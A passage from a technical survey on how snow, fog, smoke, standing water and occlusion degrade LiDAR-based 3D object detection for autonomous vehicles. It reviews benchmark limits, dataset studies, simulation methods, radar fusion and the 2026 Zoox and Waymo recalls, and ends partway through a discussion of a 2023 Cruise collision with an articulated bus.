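The 2023 benchmarks apply one corruption at a time. A vehicle on a winter motorway may encounter snow in the air, salt on the sensor window, jitter from a rough surface and a dark car ahead all at once, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A car with few returns may still be detected despite snow or a missing beam, but not both. Kong and colleagues list the lack of combined corruptions as a limitation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real corruptions occur together, and their experiment with noise in both sensors covers one such combination.

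The simple rules also differ from the failures they simulate. When a LiDAR turns or jolts during a scan, neighbouring points shift together and the whole scene skews, but the motion blur rule moves every point independently. A detector that averages over many points can cancel independent errors but not shared ones. Real crosstalk tends to produce false points at middle distances between the sensors, whereas the crosstalk rule scatters randomly chosen points around their original positions. Dirt covers a patch of the sensor window, but the rule for it deletes entire beams.

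The benchmarks also simplify driving by scoring single scans. A tracker can keep track of a car through a second of missed detections, so a failure that affects one scan in five at random is much less dangerous than one that hides the same car for five seconds, yet both produce the same AP. The averages give every corruption equal weight, however often it occurs on the road, so neither mCE nor RCE can be converted into failures per kilometre.

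Dong and colleagues compared simulated rain with real rain, using nuScenes scenes recorded in wet weather. CenterPoint scores 56.08 in simulated rain and 54.20 in real rain, and BEVFusion scores 66.13 and 68.71. The simulation is far too harsh for detectors that use only cameras, and BEVFormer scores 24.97 in simulated rain and 43.95 in real rain. The close agreement for LiDAR is only approximate evidence, because the rainy scenes contain different streets and traffic. Such differences can change scores a lot. CenterPoint scores 56.69 by day and 30.98 at night, although LiDAR emits its own light, so most of the drop probably comes from what was on the road. The comparison could not include snow or fog because the scene labels cover only sun, rain, day and night.

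## Snow: detectors tested against measured snowfall

Recordings made in real snow avoid the approximations of simulated weather, but the streets, cars and traffic in them change along with the weather, which can make results misleading. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five detectors on winter scans from Michigan and Ontario and sorted the scans by the number of snowflakes the LiDAR had picked up. Detection scores rose as the snow grew heavier, because cars in the snowier scans returned more points and this outweighed the harm from the flakes.

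### How snowflakes change a scan

A laser beam widens as it travels, so a snowflake usually blocks only part of it. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, model a beam that opens at 0.003 radians, which makes it 15 mm wide at 5 m and 150 mm wide at 50 m. Each object in the beam, whether flake or car, returns an echo with a strength proportional to

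ρ × (θ ÷ Θ) ÷ R²,

where ρ is the object's reflectivity, θ ÷ Θ the share of the beam it intercepts and R its distance. The modelled sensor turns only the strongest echo into a point.

Most false points from snow lie close to the sensor. Suppose a flake 3 mm across drifts into a beam aimed at a car 50 m away, and both reflect light equally well. At 5 m from the sensor, the flake covers a fifth of the beam, and its echo is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (50 ÷ 5)² = 25 times as strong as the car's. The scan then records a false point in mid-air instead of a point on the car. At 20 m, the same flake covers a twentieth of the beam and its echo is only a third as strong as the car's, so the point on the car remains, with 5% less intensity. Distant flakes mainly weaken the returns from objects behind them, which removes points only on dark or distant cars.

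Hahner and colleagues apply this calculation to clear scans. For each laser, their program scatters opaque spheres at random around the sensor, drawing their sizes from a published distribution for snowflakes and setting their number by the snowfall rate, up to 2.5 mm an hour. It then finds the spheres in each beam, adds up all the echoes and keeps the highest peak. It adds them because a 10-nanosecond pulse produces an echo about 3 m long, so the echoes of neighbouring flakes overlap. Unlike the earlier simulator LISA, which weakens every return according to its distance, the program weakens only the beams that hit flakes. A second step simulates the wet roads common in snow. A film of water reflects laser light away like a mirror, so the program weakens the road's returns and deletes those that fall below the noise.

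One study tested whether simulated snow prepares a detector for real snow. It trained seven detectors on 3,469 clear scans from Seeing Through Fog, a public dataset of bad-weather driving, with simulated snow added to every tenth scan, then tested them on real snowy scans from the same dataset. In heavy snow, average precision for cars was 0.5 to 2.1 points higher than with training on clear scans alone. PV-RCNN gained the most, from 39.69 to 41.79, and did not get worse in clear weather.

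Without simulated snow, the seven detectors scored 5 to 7.5 points lower in heavy snow than in clear weather, and the simulation recovered at most a little over a third of that loss. Some of the loss may not be due to snow, because the clear and snowy scans come from different drives.

### Higher scores in heavier snow

Yang and Bos used two datasets with different sensors. They built the first, *WADS 3D Object Detection Dataset (WADS-3D)* (2026), from the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS), which Michigan Technological University recorded in the very snowy Upper Peninsula of Michigan. WADS-3D, released in February 2026, has 30,104 labelled cars in 2,050 full-circle scans from a 64-beam LiDAR. KITTI-style detectors only look forward, so each scan appears twice, turned to face different ways, giving 4,100 frames. The second is the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC), for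 which Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020) drove around Waterloo, Ontario, with a 32-beam LiDAR on three days and labelled 7,000 scans.

Yang and Bos measured snowfall from the scans themselves, not with a weather instrument. They ran two filters over each scan and counted the points the filters identified as snow. The first filter, from *DSOR* (2021), picks out points unusually far from their neighbours, and the second isolates points with low intensity. The counts range from 764 to 19,386 points per frame on WADS-3D and from 142 to 4,447 on CADC, on average 9% and 7% of all points. They depend on the sensor and the filters' mistakes as well as the weather. An early project page for *Beyond the Snowflakes* announced ten detectors and snowfall intensity measurements, but the published study tests five detectors, and its snowfall measurements are these counts.

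Yang and Bos grouped the frames by snowfall level, with about the same number of labelled cars in each group. On WADS-3D, they tested detectors trained only on clear KITTI scans. CADC's sensor has half as many beams as KITTI's, so they first retrained the detectors on half of the CADC data, with the snow points filtered out. They tested these detectors on the other half with the snow left in.

AP rose with snowfall for all five detectors on WADS-3D, and less steadily on CADC. To isolate the effect of airborne snow, Yang and Bos deleted the snow points from the WADS-3D test scans and scored the detectors again. AP improved at every snowfall level, by 6.72% on average, so the snow points had been hurting detection. But AP still rose from the least to the most snowy frames, so something other than airborne snow must have made the cars in the snowier frames easier to detect.

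### Why the scores rose

Yang and Bos first broke the scores down by type of error. The number of false alarms varied without a clear pattern, while the share of missed cars fell as the snow grew heavier. They therefore looked for properties that predicted whether the detector found each labelled car. They considered properties of the car (its number of points, distance, size and mean intensity) and of the scene, including traffic density, snowfall and the complexity of the surroundings.

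The analysis had three stages. It began with Kendall's tau, which compares cars in pairs:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs.

A pair agrees if, for example, the car with more points is also the one the detector found. Yang and Bos then computed mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. It can also detect relationships that rise and then fall, which tau can miss. Both methods examine one property at a time, so they cannot show whether distance matters in itself or only because distant cars have few points. Finally, they trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict from all the properties together whether the detector would find a car, and used SHAP to divide the credit for each prediction among the properties.

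On WADS-3D, the number of points on a car had a tau of about 0.3 and the car's distance had a tau of about −0.3. Together they accounted for 40% to 50% of the random forest's feature importance, while snowfall accounted for less than 3%. On CADC, the number of points alone accounted for about 55% and mean intensity for 18%, while snowfall again accounted for almost none.

A property can explain the rising scores only if it also changes with snowfall. The average number of points per car rose with snowfall, with a correlation of 0.820 on WADS-3D and 0.733 on CADC. Mean intensity also rose on CADC (0.694). Distance had no significant trend on WADS-3D (−0.282), so the cars in heavy snow were not simply closer. The number of points is therefore the main confounder, because it varies with snowfall and also affects the score itself.

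The evidence for these correlations is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values correspond to ten snowfall levels on WADS-3D and fifteen on CADC, so each correlation is calculated from only ten or fifteen averages. The frames within a level are also not independent. CADC's 7,000 scans come from 75 short drives, and 69% of its car labels are on parked cars, so a few car parks recorded in heavy snow could shift a level's average.

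The low score for snowfall shows only that snowfall adds little information once the number of points on a car is known. It does not show that snow does little harm. Flakes hide a car mainly by blocking beams, which leaves fewer points on it. Because the random forest has the point count as an input, it attributes most of this harm to that count rather than to snowfall. The analysis also covers only missed cars, not how often flakes cause phantom objects.

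Yang and Bos suggest three reasons why cars have more points or stand out better in heavy snow. Settled snow may smooth bushes and road edges, making cars contrast more with the background. Flakes close to a car may merge with it and fill out its shape. Snow on the bodywork may also send more laser light back to the sensor, because snow scatters light in all directions, while smooth paint seen at a shallow angle reflects much of it away. They support the last explanation with a controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles using four LiDARs, in which snow made the vehicles larger and their returns stronger.

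This benefit is unreliable for vehicles on the road. A car parked overnight carries a thick layer of snow, but one that has been driving for an hour may carry little, and the moving car is usually the greater hazard. Yang and Bos have not yet tested whether pedestrians, who are smaller and don't collect snow in the same way, become easier or harder to detect.

### What each dataset can separate

Confounding also affects studies that report large losses. Yang and Bos cite an evaluation that merged four datasets and found that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50% in heavy snow. The datasets were recorded with different LiDARs, so differences between the sensors may explain part of the drop.

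| Dataset | Labels | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADC | boxes | light from heavy snowfall with one sensor | snowfall from the streets where it fell |
| CADC+ | boxes | snowy from clear weather with one vehicle | falling snow from snow on roads and cars |
| WADS | a class for every point | flakes from solid surfaces | the effect of snow on boxes |
| WADS-3D | boxes, cars only | harm from flakes from other influences, by filtering | snowy from clear weather |
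| Snowy Scenes | boxes and a class for every point | flakes from surfaces, and each model's errors on both | snowy from clear weather |

These studies define "heavy" snow differently. Pitropov and colleagues call a CADC drive heavy if a filter removes 500 to 749 points from a box that extends 4 m from the sensor in each horizontal direction. Hahner and colleagues call a scan heavy if the same filter would remove at least 80 points from a 10 m × 2 m × 2 m box in front of the vehicle. Neither figure converts into a snowfall rate, so results for heavy snow cannot be compared directly across studies.

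CADC+ comes closest to a controlled comparison. In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) searched more than 400 clear-weather recordings, made by the same vehicle in the same period, for a match to each of CADC's 74 labelled sequences. They preferred recordings from the same road, then the same direction, then the same lane. They found no close match for 21 sequences, so they used a recording of a similar place, such as another car park, for 15 of them and one with similar traffic or pedestrians for the other six.

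They then trained the detector VoxelNeXt on clear scans and tested it on both halves. Its AP for cars was 73.51 in clear weather and 64.16 in snow, a loss of more than 9 points with the same sensor and mostly the same streets. Training on snowy scans instead raised the score in snow to 67.39, so part of the loss came from unfamiliarity with snow, which more varied training data can reduce. The snow-trained detector still scored about 6 points lower in snow than the clear-trained one did in clear weather, and Tang and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to noise that training cannot remove. Training on an equal mix of clear and snowy scans, with automatically generated labels for the unannotated ones, came close to the best score in both conditions.

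This loss does not contradict the rising scores in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, because Tang and colleagues compare snow with no snow, while Yang and Bos compare more snow with less. However, one detail in CADC+ does not fit well with Yang and Bos's explanation. If lying snow adds points to cars, the cars in the snowy half should have more points than those in the clear half, but the two distributions are almost indistinguishable. Blocked beams may have cancelled the gain. The clear recordings were also made in winter, so some of the cars in them may have had snow on them.

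The newest dataset, Snowy Scenes, combines boxes with a class label for every point, including falling flakes, whereas older datasets keep the two kinds of labels separate. *Release of Snowy Scenes* (Aksoy, 2026) describes more than 5,000 labelled scans with 221,000 boxes, recorded with a 128-beam LiDAR on Finnish city streets and highways. Because the flakes are labelled, researchers can remove exactly those points and measure the effect on detection without relying on an error-prone filter. However, all the recordings are from snowy conditions and cover only 14.4 km of driving. An earlier talk, *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?* (Aksoy, 2025), announced a successor with about 800 km of driving and 50,000 labelled frames in clear, rainy, foggy and snowy weather, which would allow comparison between snow and other conditions.

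### Should a vehicle filter out snow?

Snow points can be filtered out before detection, but a 2022 paper by Vattem, Sebastian and Lukic argued that such filters are obsolete because a neural network can learn to tell flakes from objects by itself. Yang and Bos partly disagree. They found that filtering helped on WADS-3D but barely raised AP on CADC, and concluded that detectors can handle moderate snow but need a filter when a high-resolution sensor is used in extreme snowfall.

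Hahner and colleagues' results support doubts about filtering out snow. They also tested an older filter, DROR, which removes points that have too few neighbours nearby. In heavy snow, it lowered the scores of all seven detectors compared with no filtering. In clear weather, it lowered them by 2.7 to 4.5 points because it also deleted valid LiDAR returns. That is a large loss for a system that runs in all weather. A car at motorway stopping distance produces only a handful of returns, and such a filter is most likely to mistake isolated returns like these for snow.

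The contrast between WADS-3D and CADC is also less clear than Yang and Bos suggest, because the snow was not the only difference. The detectors tested on CADC had trained on half of that dataset, while those tested on WADS-3D had not trained on any data from its sensor or streets. Filtering may have helped on WADS-3D because this unfamiliarity left the detectors less able to handle clutter. The CADC result is also weak support for the view that networks learn to ignore snow, since Yang and Bos had removed the snow from the training scans. Retraining the detectors on WADS-3D, once with the flakes and once without, would settle much of the dispute.

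Filtering a snowy scan removes false points created by snowflakes but cannot restore the points they block on objects behind them, so the result still differs from a clear scan. Tang and colleagues trained VoxelNeXt on CADC scans cleaned by LiSnowNet, a neural network for removing snow. On clear test scans, this detector scored 68.82, compared with 69.16 for one trained on raw snowy scans and 73.51 for one trained on real clear scans.

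Newer filters try to delete fewer valid points. *LIORNet* (2026) adds rules based on the sensor's height and on the maximum distance at which a LiDAR can in theory sense a snowflake. A point well beyond that distance is probably a real object, even if it looks isolated. LIORNet's scores come from WADS because CADC doesn't label individual flakes, so mistaken deletions can't be identified there. Filters also need adapting to each sensor. Aksoy reports that methods that learn to remove snow without labels depend on the LiDAR's resolution.

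### Repaired scans and generated snow

Restoration methods filter out noise and also try to replace missing points. In *Weather-Robust LiDAR Perception*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) trained a network called LTDNet to remove weather noise from scans and rebuild the shapes of objects. They measured restoration quality on synthetic scans, which have clean originals for comparison, and used real bad-weather recordings to test whether detection improved. LTDNet improved the results of several detectors in rain, fog and snow. The restored points are predictions, so a vehicle should give them less weight than measured returns. For example, if snowflakes hide a pedestrian completely, a network could fill the gap with plausible road points.

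An alternative is to leave the scans unchanged and train the detector on snow. Labelled scans of real snow are scarce, so researchers generate synthetic ones. *Structure-to-Intensity Diffusion for Adverse-Weather LiDAR Generation* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative network that produces a scan's geometry first and then its intensities. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) starts from real clear-weather scans. Its system, ReaLiTy, uses LISA's physical model to add flakes and remove blocked points, and a neural network then adjusts the intensities to resemble those in real snow.

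PV-RCNN was trained on different mixtures of 4,000 scans and tested on real snow scans from CADC. The table gives AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Training scans | From KITTI | From nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Generated snow only | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Half clear, half real CADC snow | 32.6 | 29.1 |
| Half generated, half real CADC snow | 39.5 | 36.7 |
| Real CADC snow only | 47.9 | 47.9 |

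Training on generated snow gave four times the score of training on clear scans, and training on a mixture of 2,000 real snowy scans and clear ones scored higher still. Replacing the clear half of that mixture with generated snow added about 7 points. Training only on real snow from CADC scored highest, by more than 8 points.

The gap between 6.8 and 47.9 is a poor measure of the effect of snow. In CADC+, where the same vehicle recorded the clear and snowy scans, training on clear scans instead of snowy ones lowered VoxelNeXt's score in snow by about 3 points. Anand and colleagues use a different detector and test protocol, but the 41-point gap must come largely from the change of LiDAR, country and traffic. A developer whose clear-weather data come from the vehicle's own sensor should expect a much smaller gain from generated snow than the fourfold one in the table. The gains of 0.5 to 2.1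 points that Hahner and colleagues measured are a better guide.

### Braking on snow

Snow lengthens a vehicle's stopping distance and degrades its LiDAR scan. At 50 km/h on packed snow, a vehicle needs about 55 m to stop, assuming a plausible braking limit of 2 m/s² and a half-second reaction. In Hahner and colleagues' heavy-snow test, PV-RCNN trained with simulated snow had an AP of 68.39 for cars within 30 m, but only 8.85 between 50 and 80 m. The AP at that distance was already low in clear weather, at 11.69, and snow lowered it by about a quarter. Even allowing for the strict overlap rule, there is little reason to drive at 50 km/h on packed snow with this detector alone.

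Snow can also cover the sensor, an effect that scans of falling snow don't capture. Aksoy shows two LiDAR scans taken 8.5 seconds apart in wet, sticky snow, and the second is visibly degraded. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 118 m in that time. The test vehicle's radar also degraded, but more gradually. ROADVIEW, the European research project behind these tests, therefore has the vehicle estimate visibility and slipperiness as it drives. The vehicle pulls over when either leaves the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system is designed for.

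## Fog, smoke and standing water: two robotaxi recalls of 2026

In 2026, Zoox and Waymo each recalled their robotaxis after one drove into a hazard that most human drivers would have avoided. The Zoox vehicle entered heavy smoke at a fire, and the Waymo vehicle entered a flooded road. Smoke, water and fog disturb LiDAR in well-understood ways, but it is less clear whether LiDAR played any part in the two events.

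### The Zoox and Waymo recalls

Amazon-owned Zoox reported its case to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an unoccupied vehicle came upon an active fire scene on 20 June. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and nobody had marked it off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it as it reversed, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. The report doesn't name the city, but The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas.

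The recall covered 105 vehicles. Zoox described the defect as software that in certain situations "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". It first strengthened the measures that keep its vehicles away from active fires, then released new software to the whole fleet on 15 July. The company found no other similar event in its records. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US auto safety official had already complained that month of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

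Alphabet's Waymo filed its recall report in May, covering 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit on 20 April, detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The water swept the car into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026) in San Antonio (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026).

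Waymo's interim fix, applied the same day, used weather rules and map changes to keep its vehicles off faster roads where and when flooding was more likely. Waymo had no final remedy yet, so NHTSA asked for an amended report. On 20 May, with the interim fix in place, another unoccupied Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The company told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a broken water main, which weather rules cannot predict.

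Waymo returned to San Antonio in September with software it had updated to detect floodwater better, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). But on 18 November, heavy rain in San Francisco left one Waymo blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled on a flooded street, and the company suspended service, CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported. Five days later, it suspended service again before the next storm arrived.

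Neither recall is evidence of a LiDAR fault. Both reports leave the field for the cause blank and list only the automated driving system or its software as the defective component, without naming any sensor. The Waymo car did detect the water, so the known failure is in how the software responded. Zoox's wording is compatible with a sensor that measured too little, a network that had never learned to recognise smoke, or planning software with no rule for handling it.

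### What fog does to a laser pulse

Fog droplets scatter light out of a pulse on its way to an object and again on its way back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, write the echo of a solid object at distance R as

signal in fog = signal in clear air × e^(−2αR),

where α is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how quickly the fog removes light, and the 2 accounts for the return trip. A visibility of 100 m corresponds to an α of about 0.03 per metre, and halving the visibility doubles α. For a car 50 m away in such fog, 2 × 0.03 × 50 = 3, and e^(−3) is 0.05, so the sensor receives 5% of the clear-air signal. Since signals also weaken with the square of the distance, that car is as faint as the same car 224 m away in clear air.

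The last column of the table applies this formula and the square law to an object that a sensor can barely detect at 100 m in clear air.

| Visibility | α per metre | Signal left at 20 m | Signal left at 50 m | Maximum range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 82% | 61% | 70 m |
| 300 m | 0.01 | 67% | 37% | 57 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 30% | 5% | 35 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 9% | 0.25% | 24 m |

Measurements agree well with the bottom row. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) reports that visibility below 50 m cuts the range of a 64-beam scanning LiDAR from 100 m in clear conditions to 25 m. A vehicle needs 28 m to stop from 60 km/h on a dry road, so in fog this thick it would have to drive more slowly even if its detector recognised every object from the first few points.

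Droplets also scatter some light straight back to the sensor. One droplet's echo is negligible, but the echoes of neighbouring droplets add up, as those of snowflakes do. Closer droplets return stronger echoes, but the laser and receiver sit side by side and their fields of view overlap fully only after a metre or two, so the combined echo peaks at short range. Where it is stronger than the weakened echo of the solid object behind it, a false point replaces the one on the object, as happens with a snowflake close to the sensor. In one example calculated by Hahner and colleagues, thick fog returns a stronger echo than an object 30 m away.

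The number of false points that fog produces depends on what lies behind it. In one real scan, beams that hit a hill on the left of the road produced few false points, while beams towards open ground behind a guardrail on the right produced many. Fog therefore tends to fill empty directions with points, which is a problem for a detector that should report those directions as free.

Some sensors can report the last return of each pulse as well as the strongest. The last return more often comes from a solid object, but last returns still include many false points in dense fog. Hahner and colleagues tried keeping only the points that appeared in both sets of returns, which raised the score of the detector PV-RCNN in dense fog from 46.00 to 46.18.

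### Detectors in real fog

Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs during 0.01% of typical driving in North America, so recordings of it are rare. To build the Seeing Through Fog dataset, they drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019 with two LiDARs, radar and several kinds of camera. Of about 1.4 million frames, some 10,000 show dense fog (visibility below 100 m) and 22,000 show light fog (visibility below 1 km). They labelled every hundredth frame and added 1,500 labelled frames from a fog chamber, with visibility set to 30, 40 or 50 m.

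That is enough foggy data to test a detector but not to train one, so Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to clear scans. For every point, their program computes the weakened echo of the object and the echo of the fog in front of it, in steps of 10 cm. If the object's echo is stronger, the point keeps its position and only loses intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point along the beam to the peak of the fog echo. It then multiplies the new distance by a random factor between a half and two, since the false points would otherwise all lie on a circle around the sensor.

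They trained five detectors on the dataset's clear scans, with and without this fog added, and tested them on real scans. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Part-A² is a two-stage detector that also predicts where on the object each point lies.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Dense fog, trained with simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.05 | 70.17 | 46.00 | 47.38 |
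| PointRCNN | 76.52 | 71.48 | 45.03 | 47.99 |
| SECOND | 75.20 | 70.07 | 42.99 | 44.01 |
| Part-A² | 73.79 | 65.88 | 38.15 | 42.75 |
| PointPillars | 74.64 | 68.47 | 35.23 | 39.14 |

Light fog lowered the detectors' scores by 5 to 8 points, and dense fog lowered them by 31 to 39. Training with simulated fog recovered between 3% and 13% of the dense-fog loss, a smaller share than the best result with simulated snow. It did little harm in clear weather. Pedestrian detection improved by 5 points with PointRCNN but fell by one point with PV-RCNN.

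A small recovery would be expected on physical grounds, since most distant cars return nothing in dense fog. As in the snow tests, part of the loss may also come from differences between the streets recorded. Even so, the loss is much larger than in the benchmarks. The simulated fog in Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C lowered PV-RCNN's score by only 5 points, averaged over its severities.

The realism of a fog simulation depends on droplet sizes as well as visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) replaced the usual visibility-based estimate of backscatter with one calculated from the sizes of real droplets. In strong fog that forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface, this produced more false points and lowered detection accuracy for cars by about 10%. The two methods gave comparable results in moderate fog, so the visibility-based estimate is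 most optimistic in strong fog.

### Smoke

Smoke weakens a pulse by the same mechanism, but it comes in plumes whose density changes within a few metres and a few seconds. A single value of α no longer describes the path, so the exponent becomes twice the sum of α over every metre the pulse crosses. If a person can see 5 m inside a plume, α is about 0.6. A plume of that density 5 m thick, with clear air on either side, leaves e^(−2 × 0.6 × 5) = 0.25% of the signal, as much as 50 m of the thickest fog in the table above. Because the plume begins abruptly, its false points should gather along its near edge and may look like a solid wall.

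Fog droplets are mostly several micrometres across, much larger than the 0.9-micrometre wavelength of a typical automotive laser, and they dim visible light and laser light about equally. Most smoke particles are smaller than a micrometre and dim visible light more than laser light. How far a person can see is therefore a less reliable guide to LiDAR range in smoke than in fog.

Most of the recent smoke tests come from robots that use LiDAR to work out their own position by matching each scan to earlier ones. For *AF-RLIO* (2025), researchers drove a small wheeled robot with a 16-beam LiDAR and a forward radar through an outdoor area filled with smoke from generators. The smoke shortened the LiDAR's range and hid large parts of its view, and even where the smoke was thinner, the points were inaccurate. A method that relied on LiDAR and motion sensors failed immediately, with an average position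 error of 12.8 m, compared with 0.55 m for *AF-RLIO*, which also uses the radar. Good points returned only gradually as the smoke cleared.

Two runs in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) show that smoke can also make a LiDAR fail in different ways. In one run the measurements grew steadily worse, and in the other, which went through a tunnel, they stopped, so the system needs two alarms. The first uses a neural network trained to reproduce the features of healthy scans, and goes off when its reproduction error grows. The second goes off when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. Both are slow for road driving. A car at 60 km/h travels 25 m in 1.5 seconds, and the first alarm averages the error over the latest 50 estimates, which is five seconds of data from a sensor that scans ten times a second.

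### Radar as a remedy

Automotive radar usually operates at 77 GHz. Its waves are about 4 mm long, far larger than any fog droplet or smoke particle, so they pass through almost unhindered. The review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) reports that fog and smoke have a negligible effect on these waves but affect LiDAR more than any other sensor. In *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026), LiDAR mapping in a tunnel deteriorated as the smoke thickened. In very dense smoke, the fusion method excluded the LiDAR's position estimate and relied mainly on several radars.

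Radar can find a car's own position more easily than it can detect a pedestrian, because finding a position takes only a few fixed landmarks. The radar on Bijelic and colleagues' test car has an angular resolution of 1°, or one measurement every 0.9 m at a distance of 50 m. At that distance, the rear of a car spans two radar measurements, but about ten columns of points from a LiDAR with 0.2° spacing. Newer "4D" radars also measure height and speed, but their points are still sparse.

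Bijelic and colleagues combined camera, LiDAR, radar and a laser-lit infrared camera in one network that weights each sensor by its entropy, a measure of how much information its data contain at each point in the image. They trained it only on clear-weather data. On their hard test cases, it beat the best earlier fusion methods by more than 8 points of AP, both in clear conditions and in fog and snow.

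*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many later studies set an easier test because their training and test data contain the same kinds of weather. Some also use simulated fog. The radar review describes experiments that add fog to recorded LiDAR or camera data and combine the altered data with real radar data, and one that imitates smoke by deleting whole LiDAR scans. These experiments show what happens when LiDAR is impaired but radar still works, which is realistic for fog but less so for heavy rain or snow.

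In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used K-Radar, a dataset of camera, LiDAR and 4D radar recordings from real fog, rain and snow. They observed that severe weather can leave only a few LiDAR and radar points on an object, and they added a camera to two existing detectors that fuse LiDAR with radar. Naively adding the camera helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or even lowered the score, because snow or rain covered parts of the camera's view.

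Their remedy estimates how reliable each part of the image is. During training, the network compares image features with LiDAR and radar features at the same place. It learns that agreement signals a clear view from images that people have labelled as clean or fully obscured. It then multiplies the features at each pixel by 0.2 + 0.8 × reliability, so a pixel with zero reliability, such as one behind a wet patch on the lens, keeps a fifth of its weight. Average precision was up to 7.4 points higher than with the LiDAR-radar detectors, a gain that reflects the value of the camera, not the radar. The scores cover only a strip of road 72 m long and less than 13 m wide, and the K-Radar score counts only ordinary cars.

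A laser with a longer wavelength could also help. In a fog-chamber test in *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026), noise completely hid the scene from a near-infrared LiDAR, while a mid-infrared one measured the shape of a steel target. The target was 1.62 m away, so the test is weak evidence that a mid-infrared LiDAR could detect a car at 50 m.

### Wet roads and standing water

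Unlike fog, flat water removes points without adding any nearby. A dry road scatters some of a shallow beam back to the sensor, but calm water reflects most of it forward, away from the sensor. A beam from a LiDAR 2 m above the road meets the surface 30 m ahead at less than 4°. At that angle, smooth water reflects away about two thirds of the light, according to the Fresnel equations. The remaining third enters the water, scatters off the road underneath and loses more light on the way out. The sensor receives roughly a fifteenth of what a dry road would return, and deeper water absorbs much of that.

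At 10 m the beam is steeper, less than a third of the light reflects away, and a shallow puddle returns about a quarter as much light as dry road. The car therefore detects the water best when it is very close, but stopping from 64 km/h, the speed limit on the San Antonio road, takes about 32 m even on dry asphalt. Damp roads weaken the return less because their rough texture still breaks the surface, and ripples and muddy water also reduce the loss.

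Light reflected off the water may hit a wall or a parked car on the far side and return the same way. The sensor calculates the object's position as if the light had traveled in a straight line, which places it below the road, so a flooded dip can appear in the scan as a pit with objects in it.

A gap among the road points is therefore hard to interpret. Water can cause it, but so can a trench, which the beams enter without hitting the road, or dark, dry asphalt far ahead that returns too little light. The gap also does not show how deep the water is, since a 2 cm puddle and a 1 m flood can both reflect the beam away. A vehicle that brakes for every gap will stop for puddles and dark asphalt, but one that treats gaps as open road may drive into a flood.

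Radar is of limited use here because calm water also mirrors millimetre waves. Reflections on wet roads, which Waymo (2022) lists among the ways weather affects its vehicles, can help a camera-based detector find water but can also mislead it. A stored map of the road's height is more useful because still water is level. If the water's edge meets the road 60 cm above the lowest point on the map, the water is 60 cm deep at that point. This method requires an up-to-date map and a view of the whole edge, and it cannot detect a strong current.

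Motor1 describes two layers of flood detection in Waymo's cars. One looks for a flooded road ahead so that the car can stop and turn around, and the other stops the car once it is in the water. The second is a weak safeguard on a fast road, because at 64 km/h a car with a half-second reaction time travels another 9 m into the flood before it begins to brake.

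## Occlusion: a hidden bus section and a hidden child

Fog weakens a laser pulse, but a parked van blocks it completely, so everything behind the van is missing from the scan. Occlusion is partial if some points remain on the hidden object and full if none do, and a better detector helps only when it is partial.

### The bus that hid its own front

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two rigid sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the software perceived both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would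 move with it, so the car braked too late. Autoblog (2023) reported that the car was travelling at about 10 mph (16 km/h) and that the crash damaged its front but injured nobody.

The front section was fully occluded, but the rear section was in plain view. A surface that large returns thousands of points at a distance of a few metres, and a car at 16 km/h needs less than 4 m to stop, so a shortage of LiDAR points is an unlikely cause. The software gave the remembered front section more weight than the visible rear section, although the two are joined and must move together.

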